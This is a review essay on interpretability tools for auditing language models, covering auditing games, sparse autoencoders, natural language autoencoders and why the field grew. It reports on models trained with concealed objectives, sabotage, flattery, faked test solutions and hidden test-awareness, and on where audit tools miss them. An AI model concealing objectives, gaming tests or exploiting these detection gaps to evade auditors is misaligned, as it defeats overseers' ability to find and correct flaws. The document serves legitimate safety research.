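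The evidence for discovery is still mostly a collection of examples, and a fair baseline for them is hard to find. Logistic regression also found the dataset flaws, but only after SAEs had shown the researchers what to look for, so it might not have found them alone. But people might also have found them just by reading the data carefully. A fair test would give several teams the same model with a hidden flaw, let only some of them use SAEs, and compare what they find.

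## Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and people who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. The organisers can check the investigators' reports against the truth, whereas if investigators find nothing wrong with a commercial model, nobody can tell whether the model is fine or they missed something. The organisers can also let only some of the investigators use SAEs, which provides a comparison that earlier claims about discovery lacked.

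A game can also measure false alarms if some of the models have no flaw. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a person and an automated assistant three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing. The audit identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless models. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

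### Chocolate in an omelette

An earlier game had a target that was much harder to catch. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model with a hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward models that grade its answers. The organisers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, even in one for an omelette. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that all 52 biases were real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

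The organisers trained the model to show 47 of the 52 behaviours and used the other five to check what it had learned. The model showed those five as well. Because the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models like them, the organisers could be fairly confident that it was pursuing high scores in general and hadn't just picked up 47 separate habits. At first the model readily admitted this motive, so they also trained it to hide the motive.

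Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. After a period of open-ended work, the organisers showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams answered correctly.

The teams catalogued the model's odd behaviors, asked it to rate its own traits (its answer for sycophancy was 8.5 out of 10), tried to trick it into revealing hidden information, and looked through SAE features. The breakthrough was finding the very small part of the training data that described the biases, which let them read the full list or ask the model for everything it had learned about reward models. The one team without access to the training data failed.

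That suggests the data mattered a lot, but one team can fail for many reasons. The teams had different members and different levels of access to the model, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. Real flaws are also unlikely to come with a few documents that fully explain them.

### Ninety minutes and a search engine

The best-performing team used sparse autoencoders, and one of its researchers found the planted documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the features that became active. One feature responded to descriptions of reward-model biases, and the training texts that activated it most led the researcher directly to the planted documents.

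The researchers later found that semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the planted documents as well as the SAE did when given the same prompt. The prompt and the documents are both about an AI system behaving badly, so semantic search could match them without looking inside the model. The SAE had at first seemed to extract information the model had learned but did not disclose, but its result may only reflect this shared topic.

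The task was fairly realistic and had a known answer, but the SAE's success lost most of its value as evidence once someone tried a simple baseline, much as SHIFT's had.

SAEs did better when the auditor started with only an odd behavior, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for text like that recipe turns up more recipes, but the SAE features active while the model writes it include some for reward-model biases as well as cooking. By switching the bias features on and off, the researchers also showed that they were partly responsible for the chocolate.

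This result is more relevant to real audits, which often start with some odd behaviour and no theory about it. But the recipe was a weak search query. An auditor who instead searched for a description of the problem, such as an AI that adds chocolate to dishes where it doesn't belong, might well find the planted documents, since they discuss that bias. Anthropic wrote that its work "doesn't tell us if interpretability provides value for alignment audits in practice".

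### Auditors that can play again

A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce, and four teams are too few to compare auditing tools. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same game to agents, which are language models that can use software and work through a task on their own. An agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can compare many runs with a tool to many runs without it.

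The investigator agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Combining runs can help this much even if no single run gets any better. If each run has a 13% chance of success, four independent runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time, although someone would still have to recognise which run was right.

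Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 other planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic has used both agents to help audit its commercial models.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning the game. However, the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so its success rate may overstate its ability. The agent also struggled in ways that a person wouldn't, such as losing track during long investigations, so a tool that helps it may not help a human auditor, or may help for different reasons.

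The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, including the planted documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. A 2026 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal of interpretability research, raises two concerns. An SAE may amount to a complicated form of semantic search, and it may miss concepts that are rare in its training data or that a model pieces together from many documents. In the paper's repeat of the audit, which was mainly meant to test a newer method, SAEs trained on general text again gave no reliable benefit.

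A company auditing its own model has the training data, so it can meet this condition. But a model could learn to chase rewards because doing so worked, without being trained on documents about biased reward models. An SAE would then have much less data from which to learn the relevant feature.

### Fifty-six flawed models

Nearly all of this evidence about SAEs came from a single flawed model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (March 2026) released 56 flawed models, all based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some flatter every user, some give Anthropic's researchers only praise but treat everyone else normally, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy.

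The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, using either example conversations that show it or invented documents that describe it. They then gave the models either weaker or stronger training against confessing. The combinations produced 56 models.

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated every target model. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. It ran 16 investigations per model in each configuration, 11,648 in total. The agent ended each run with up to ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

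Audits using chat alone succeeded about 37% of the time, while those using the best tools succeeded over 50% of the time. The best tools were all black-box, meaning they use only a model's input and output text. One is text completion, in which the target continues ordinary text instead of answering as a chatbot. It may then reveal things it has learned not to say in conversation.

Text completion helped the agent only with scaffolding, in which another language model writes up to 100 varied openings and the agent gets back all the continuations at once. In a revised version of their paper, Sheshadri and colleagues report 35.5% for chat alone, about 35% for text completion and 58% for scaffolded text completion.

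Interpretability tools gave mixed results. The revised paper compares the average of five such tools with chat alone:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confessing | Change in success rate with interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | up 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | weaker | roughly unchanged |
| Documents | stronger | down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | stronger | down 3.8 points |

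The most useful of the five were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a steering vector that pushed models towards confessing. A different steering vector, meant to make the target more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four types of model.

SAEs did help with one model that was biased against regulating AI. With chat alone, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With a list of SAE features, several of them about regulation and governance, it succeeded in 8 of 16. But the researchers picked this example because the tool had made a difference, and other tools did better, with 14 successes for activation oracles and 15 for scaffolded text completion.

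### Finding evidence and using it

Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool both with and without an agent. For the test without an agent, they ran the tool on a flawed model and asked a judge, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour, whether the output contained evidence of it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's full investigations, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

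Sometimes the agent just didn't use what it had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. When it could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. It then missed behaviours it would normally have found itself.

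Even when the agent looked at the right evidence, it could fail to form the right hypothesis. One type of model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are an obvious clue if you already know about this behavior. The agent saw them but asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

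These losses multiply, so a tool that works very well in isolation can be of little use in an audit. In a hypothetical example, an agent uses a tool in a third of its runs, the tool shows good evidence in 90% of those runs, and the agent draws the right conclusion from that evidence half the time. The tool succeeds 90% of the time when tested by itself, but it leads to a discovery in only 15% of investigations.

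Testing a tool without an agent is therefore a proxy, somewhat like scoring an SAE by its reconstruction loss, though a better one because it at least measures whether the output is relevant to the flaw. It takes far fewer resources than running full investigations, and Sheshadri and colleagues used it to improve their tools before the main experiment. But a judge who already knows the flaw can easily recognise a clue to it, and auditors of real models don't have that knowledge.

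Part of the gap may come from the investigator. A more capable agent or an experienced person might have followed up the programming clue, and the researchers think the gap may narrow as agents improve. The poor results for SAEs on AuditBench partly reflect how well a small language model could use them.

### Is a planted flaw like a real one?

The training method made a large difference to the agent's success rate, even though the 14 behaviours were the same. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the latter models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. A researcher would conclude that interpretability tools help auditors if they tested only the easiest models, but that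 the tools get in the way if they tested only the hardest.

A later method has the same limitation. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a flawed model with the model it started from and isolates the dominant pattern in how its parameters changed. This method substantially outperformed earlier ones on the AuditBench models trained on documents, but did little better than the baseline on those trained on conversations. A black-box method in the same study performed equally well using only the models' predictions.

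In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training more systematically. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a model that talked about submarines constantly would probably be easier to catch with any tool.

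Some models were still much easier to read than others. The ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. But when the researchers worked a quirk into part of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might develop, the resulting model was often among the hardest to read.

Quirks were also harder to detect when a model learned them from another model. The researchers trained a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these students 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for models that had learned it directly. This may be because text written to plant a quirk has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, whereas the students learned from another model's ordinary answers.

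SAEs produced so little signal in this study that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. The strongest results for the other tools generally required comparing the flawed model with a clean original, which auditors of commercial models often don't have. The models had only about a billion parameters, though, and a preference for Italian food is very different from deception, so the results may not hold for larger models with dangerous flaws.

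In these studies, researchers had planted every flaw. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at strange behaviour that nobody had intended. In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program, Google's Gemma 3 wrote that a function would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. An automated investigator then renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", and the mistake appeared only once in 30 attempts. The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

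The researchers turned thousands of experiments like this into a test for interpretability tools. A language model reads the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimates the probability that the change would make a large difference to the behaviour. In some runs it could also use SAEs, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, a newer method that describes activations in words. None of these tools improved its predictions, across two target models and predictors from three companies. An overnight automated search for better prompts and settings didn't change this result.

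Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws may be easier to find because they tend to show up in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, such as the concept of reward models in the middle of a recipe, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of a natural mistake is usually something in the prompt, where anyone can see it. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never stated that one led to the other.

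This test may underrate the tools. It includes only behaviour that a change to the prompt can explain, so a careful reader of the conversation has a good chance of finding the explanation without any tools. A hidden objective acquired during training could look more like the planted cases. The tools also couldn't change the model's activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. This rule excluded the kind of intervention that had linked the bias features to the chocolate. The null result is decent evidence that success on planted flaws doesn't automatically carry over to natural behaviour, and weaker evidence that SAEs would miss a real hidden objective.

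The 90-minute win misled anyone who took it as proof that SAEs could extract secrets that simpler methods would miss. We still don't know whether SAEs make audits of commercial models more reliable. Karvonen and colleagues point out that companies use interpretability tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test without mentioning it. The tools may well have been right about that model, but nobody can check independently.

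## Natural language autoencoders

An SAE gives an auditor a list of active features, which someone still has to interpret together. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead trained language models to describe activations in sentences. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 and has used it to investigate at least three of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. So the bet is already growing, although many of the descriptions contain false claims and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

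### From numbers to words and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor predicts the original activation from those passages alone.

The two models train together on activations from a large body of text. The reconstructor learns to move its output closer to the right activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Researchers track progress with the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

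$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.6. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

This reward doesn't require a description to be true. If the verbalizer wrote "Paris" whenever a text was about dogs, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Paris" into the activation for dogs, the pair would score very well. In some early runs, the text became garbled while FVE rose.

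The researchers prevent this with a warm start. Claude reads pieces of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the point where each one stops. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this style, much like the drift penalty in learning from human feedback. FVE is typically about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and for the Claude models in the study it reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

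The method requires a lot of compute. Raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 16 data-centre chips a day and a half. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Why did Claude answer in Russian?

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the cause, because the NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

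The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker of English. The researchers guessed that its training data contained foreign prompts translated into English and paired with untranslated replies. They later found such data. This is good evidence because the descriptions led to a specific, falsifiable guess about something outside the model.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this.

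How much the descriptions added is less clear. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original method, gave Claude Opus a plain account of the behaviour in each of four case studies, including these two. Opus could guess the cause every time without seeing any descriptions. Guessing is easier once someone has picked out the important facts, and a list of guesses doesn't tell an investigator which one to check first. But given this result, the Russian case can't establish that the NLA found something a careful reader would have missed.

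Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. When Opus was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. Opus then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time.

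A later experiment on Gemma 3 shows why such edits need a control. Gemma was asked for the smallest positive whole number $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite (not prime), and it answered 561 instead of 6. According to the description, it was looking for the smallest pseudoprime, a composite number that passes a test for primes, and 561 is a well-known example. When researchers corrected the description and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered correctly. But across 65 problems that seemed suitable for this method, steering with the problem's own vector fixed 11, while steering with one from a randomly chosen other problem fixed 10. Often some perturbation was enough to change the answer, even if it came from an unrelated correction.

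### Suspicions the model doesn't mention

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect this recognition even when Opus 4.6 didn't write about it. They described its activations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing recognition if any description referred to a test.

They couldn't look up what the model believed, so they made three changes that should affect its belief and checked whether the measure moved with them:

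- They compared tests with real use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.
- They steered the model towards or away from awareness of being in a test. The measure rose or fell as expected on all six tests they tried.
- They rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed level on all eleven tests, although several of the differences could be chance.

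Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the rate as 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

These percentages are useful only for comparisons. If one description in 1,000 mentions a test by mistake and each transcript has 50 descriptions, about 5% of transcripts would wrongly count as aware. The measure can also be too low. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote that it suspected a test.

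Šekrst and Geld (2026) dispute what the measure tracks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, they object that all three changes could affect something other than a belief, such as how artificial the prompt looks. A verbalizer is also a language model, so it might recognise a contrived blackmail story from the activation and infer by itself that the story is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could add its own inferences.

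The steering result is harder to explain away because the steering vector came from prompts that told the model it was in a test. But if researchers add the idea of a test to the activations and the description then mentions a test, this mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect the idea. The results are decent evidence that NLAs detect something related to tests, but weaker evidence about what the model believed.

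The obvious baseline is a linear probe, which the researchers concede might work as well as the NLA. Another baseline is to ask the model whether it was being tested. The researchers prefer the NLA to asking because the question could prompt the model to reconsider the whole transcript, and a deceptive model could lie.

### An audit without the training data

Anthropic also repeated the auditing game in which a model hides its aim of exploiting reward models. This time the researchers trained the NLA and the SAE only on general text, and in the hardest condition the investigating agent could not search the planted documents either.

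Anthropic reports that agents found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of runs with the NLA and in under 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools, including the SAE. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for the reason the model added it.

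This is the most persuasive result for NLAs, since it involves a practical task with a known answer and a comparison with other tools. But the result depended on the choice of layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The successful one used a layer just before the midpoint, where earlier research on the same model had already found the relevant concept. Someone auditing for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs.

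The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules gave it too little. The change seems reasonable and applied to SAEs too, but it makes the success rates hard to compare with earlier ones. When agents could search the model's original training documents, including the planted ones, search alone did well and the NLA didn't help.

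### Starting from falsehoods

The warm start relies on Claude's guesses. To test what happens if those guesses are wrong, researchers used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one normally. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in its descriptions false. A stronger Claude model then judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text Qwen had been reading.

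| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the two NLAs reconstructed almost equally well, although one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Training also made the normal NLA less truthful while its score improved. The final FVE alone would have given no reason to suspect that the second NLA had learned from falsehoods.

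The false descriptions contained some truth, since Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie. The passage about that word seems to carry much of the information. An NLA trained only on those final passages still reached an FVE of 0.67.

Training can remove some errors. When the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every description, reinforcement learning removed it within the first 12% of training. The sentence was always the same, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so the same pressure doesn't remove it.

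The study used one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's version. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Different models graded the two NLAs, so the exact gap is uncertain. But the Opus NLA had an FVE of only 0.61, which was lower than the other NLA's even though its claims were more accurate.

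Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warned about false claims from the start. They advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby words, which are more often true. This advice is sensible for claims about the text, which anyone can check. But auditors care most about claims concerning the model's reasoning, and nobody has measured how well the advice works for those.

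### What the reconstructor needs

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much individual claims affect the reconstruction score. He took descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score depended on the gist.

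The 2% is a lower bound. In a related check, the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test misses as much, the true figure might be 7% or 8%, and the great majority of specific claims would still be unchecked.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose content he knew exactly. In all five ordinary runs, the model writing the descriptions and the reconstructor developed a private code, in which false wording such as "Paris" stood for something else, in this case dogs. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of that wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in the Claude NLAs, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly.

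Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that a linear probe can always read certain facts. In a model with 160 million parameters, this let a probe catch false claims even after an adversary had edited the descriptions to keep the reconstruction score high. But developers must choose the facts in advance, which gives up one of the main attractions of NLAs, their ability to reveal things nobody thought to look for.

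False claims can still be informative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that someone's real name came next, but listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, more than 75% of claims were unsupported or wrong. Yet a reader model that saw only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

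Lek and colleagues then retrained NLAs on three open models. As FVE rose, the descriptions became more useful for telling similar texts apart, but they also contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. The correlation between FVE and a combined index of these faults was between 0.78 and 0.96. Both measures rose during training, so they would correlate whether or not one caused the other, and the correlation doesn't prove that better reconstruction requires more false claims. When they rewarded descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of possible activations, not just predicting one, the faults increased less and most of the gain in usefulness remained.

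Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, as a number plate identifies a car without giving any information about its engine. Results from Slava Chalnev's independent version of the method fit this view. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

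### When more training makes it worse

Dan Mossing, one of the original researchers, returned to these problems with Marco Bazzani in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). They accept that false claims make NLAs hard to rely on. They built tests closer to an auditor's work and used them to compare ways of training NLAs for Qwen3-8B.

Some of the tests measure whether a description reveals things the model has picked up but can't report, such as an essay writer's native language. Qwen guessed such facts more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. An auditor with a stronger model may therefore learn more by having it read the transcript, but this isn't possible when the model being audited is the strongest available.

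Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a judge that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which is an easy way to avoid errors. Using it only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere. They also fed activations from many layers to the verbalizer, which could make it less important to guess the right layer.

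Scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, scores for revealing how Qwen solved maths problems and when a book was written declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern when they optimized too hard against a reward model. A team that trained its NLA for as long as FVE kept rising would have had a worse tool for some audits.

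Results from outside Anthropic also include a success. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described how the activations of models trained to keep a word secret differed from those of the original models. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. As with other tools, the method worked on a planted secret and needed a clean original model for comparison.

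### Where more money would help

A higher FVE is not a good reason to spend more on NLAs. FVE was a misleading sign of truthfulness, and after early training it was a poor guide to how useful NLAs were for auditing. SAE researchers had the same difficulty with reconstruction loss, but a fluent paragraph about what Claude is thinking is much easier to believe than a list of SAE features, which looks like something that needs interpreting.

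The hidden-objective audit justifies further investment, mainly to find out whether its result generalises. It is unclear whether NLAs help in real audits, since the clearest success involved one planted flaw and Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit on natural behaviour. A good next step would be to test whether an NLA helps an agent find the hidden behaviours in AuditBench's flawed models, including those on which earlier tools did worse than chat alone. This would take relatively few resources because Anthropic has already released an NLA for the underlying Llama model. That NLA may work on the flawed models, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well to versions of a model with further training, although they did not study this carefully.

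The Russian replies suggest a way to test NLAs on natural behaviour. The next time a model does something strange, one team could list the likely causes using only the transcripts, while another used both the transcripts and the NLA. Both teams would rank their guesses before anyone searched the training data. If the NLA team repeatedly ranked the true cause higher, that would be a much stronger reason to fund larger NLAs than another gain in reconstruction.

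## Reasons for growth other than evidence

Anthropic started using natural language autoencoders on its own models before anyone knew whether they help with flaws that researchers hadn't planted. Interpretability has grown in a similar way. In a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the podcaster Robert Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

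One headcount puts technical AI safety at about 600 people. It classes ten organisations as interpretability groups, with about 120 staff between them, or a fifth of the field. Six of the ten date from 2024. The fifth is a rough estimate, because the headcount counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff as interpretability researchers and none of Google DeepMind's 30.

Results can explain part of this growth, since SAEs looked promising when those six groups started. But simpler methods beat SAEs in most of the practical tests that followed, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) acknowledges mounting concern that much of its own field's work has had no practical impact. At least some people must have come for other reasons.

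### Teachers and free tools

ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety, ended its June 2023 session with 16 research projects, 14 of them about interpretability (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, 2023). Anthropic didn't publish *Towards Monosemanticity* until that October, so the paper's sparse autoencoder results can't explain the students' choices.

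An organiser of the course objected to Segerie using it as evidence, because the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork rather than to advance safety research. But the organiser explained the 14 projects by saying that students had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting interpretability work. The organiser then joined a programme in which Nanda mentors new researchers.

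That programme, MATS, pairs newcomers with established researchers. Nanda told Wiblin that he takes on about eight people every six months. If all of them stayed in technical AI safety, one mentor would add about 16 researchers a year to a field that has been growing by roughly 100 a year. Nanda also thinks interpretability has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control. This advantage could easily grow, since people who learn a method are well placed to teach it to the next group.

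Interpretability research is also cheap to start. Researchers can study a model that somebody else has trained, and Nanda points out that an expensive tool such as an SAE can be reused many times once it is trained. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which let outsiders use SAEs without training them. A release like that attracts users whether or not the tool works well. It also makes the tool much easier to test, and Wu and colleagues used Gemma Scope for the comparison in which SAEs did worse than prompting.

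### Results people enjoy

Nanda calls interpretability a bit of a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that technically minded people find hard to leave alone, and says he finds its problems very pretty. Some results also appeal to the public, such as Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic released in May 2024.

Segerie suspected that the appeal of interpretability lowers people's standards. In 2023, researchers found text that could break the safety training of leading language models, without looking inside those models. He thought the AI safety community would have been far more excited if interpretability researchers had found such text by studying a model's internals. Nobody can check that, but when people celebrate a result, it is useful to ask whether they would be as excited if a different method had produced it.

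Attractive results are also easier to publish. Developers of each new SAE design could use reconstruction scores to report a precise improvement over the last one. A researcher who needs publications could reasonably have kept working on new designs throughout 2024, even though the papers gave funders little reason to expect a more useful method.

### Advocates, funders and existing teams

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for more interpretability research. Only a month earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced that it was making basic SAE research a lower priority. Some of the benefits Amodei described don't depend on catching dangerous models. He hoped, for example, that interpretability would help scientists learn biology from models that predict DNA and protein sequences, and that it might one day help people judge whether an AI system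 is sentient. It is hard to say how many hires or grants the essay led to, but a chief executive can direct his own company's money to research he favors.

Funders can make a research area grow by announcing what they want to fund. OpenAI's $10 million grant programme of December 2023 invited proposals on interpretability, which gave researchers with several ideas a financial reason to choose interpretability. The programme was announced more than a year before the main practical tests of SAEs.

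An existing team can also keep a programme going after its original method disappoints. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains how his team now selects problems. The team starts with what would help advanced AI go well, narrows this to problems on which interpretability researchers have an advantage, and then keeps those it can study on present models. The second step is sensible for a manager whose team already has particular skills. But it also means that people hired partly to work on one method influence which problems get attention after that method has lost favour.

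*Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on this newer approach, which applies simple tools to concrete safety problems.

Reputation may also be a reason for growth. Segerie felt that some safety research at large companies is meant to make their work on more powerful AI look legitimate. He offered no direct evidence of this, and a company that sincerely wanted safer models would also publish impressive safety research.

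### Did investment outrun results?

Segerie's main complaint in 2023 was that other methods could probably achieve almost any goal of interpretability more easily. He was especially sceptical of the plan to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognising danger, and a model can be deceptive even if none of its parts looks suspicious. He wanted fewer junior researchers in the area and asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI to write down what they expected to achieve. He was less sure that interpretability took up too many senior researchers.

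In the discussion under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, said he personally saw interpretability mainly as a bet on new capabilities that other safety methods could use. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, each could criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. On this view, interpretability could be useful even if it never fully explained a model, although nobody had yet shown that it would improve debate.

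Another researcher, Richard Ngo, strongly disagreed with judging novel science by benefits that people can already describe. He thought interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and suggested that so many people work on it mainly because they don't see equally promising alternatives. But he agreed that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight, given Segerie's figures for junior researchers.

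Segerie later became more optimistic about interpretability, mostly because of SAEs and the related methods called representation engineering, but he stood by his view of the field's priorities. Given how SAEs did in practical tests, some of his original doubts may have been more accurate than his later optimism.

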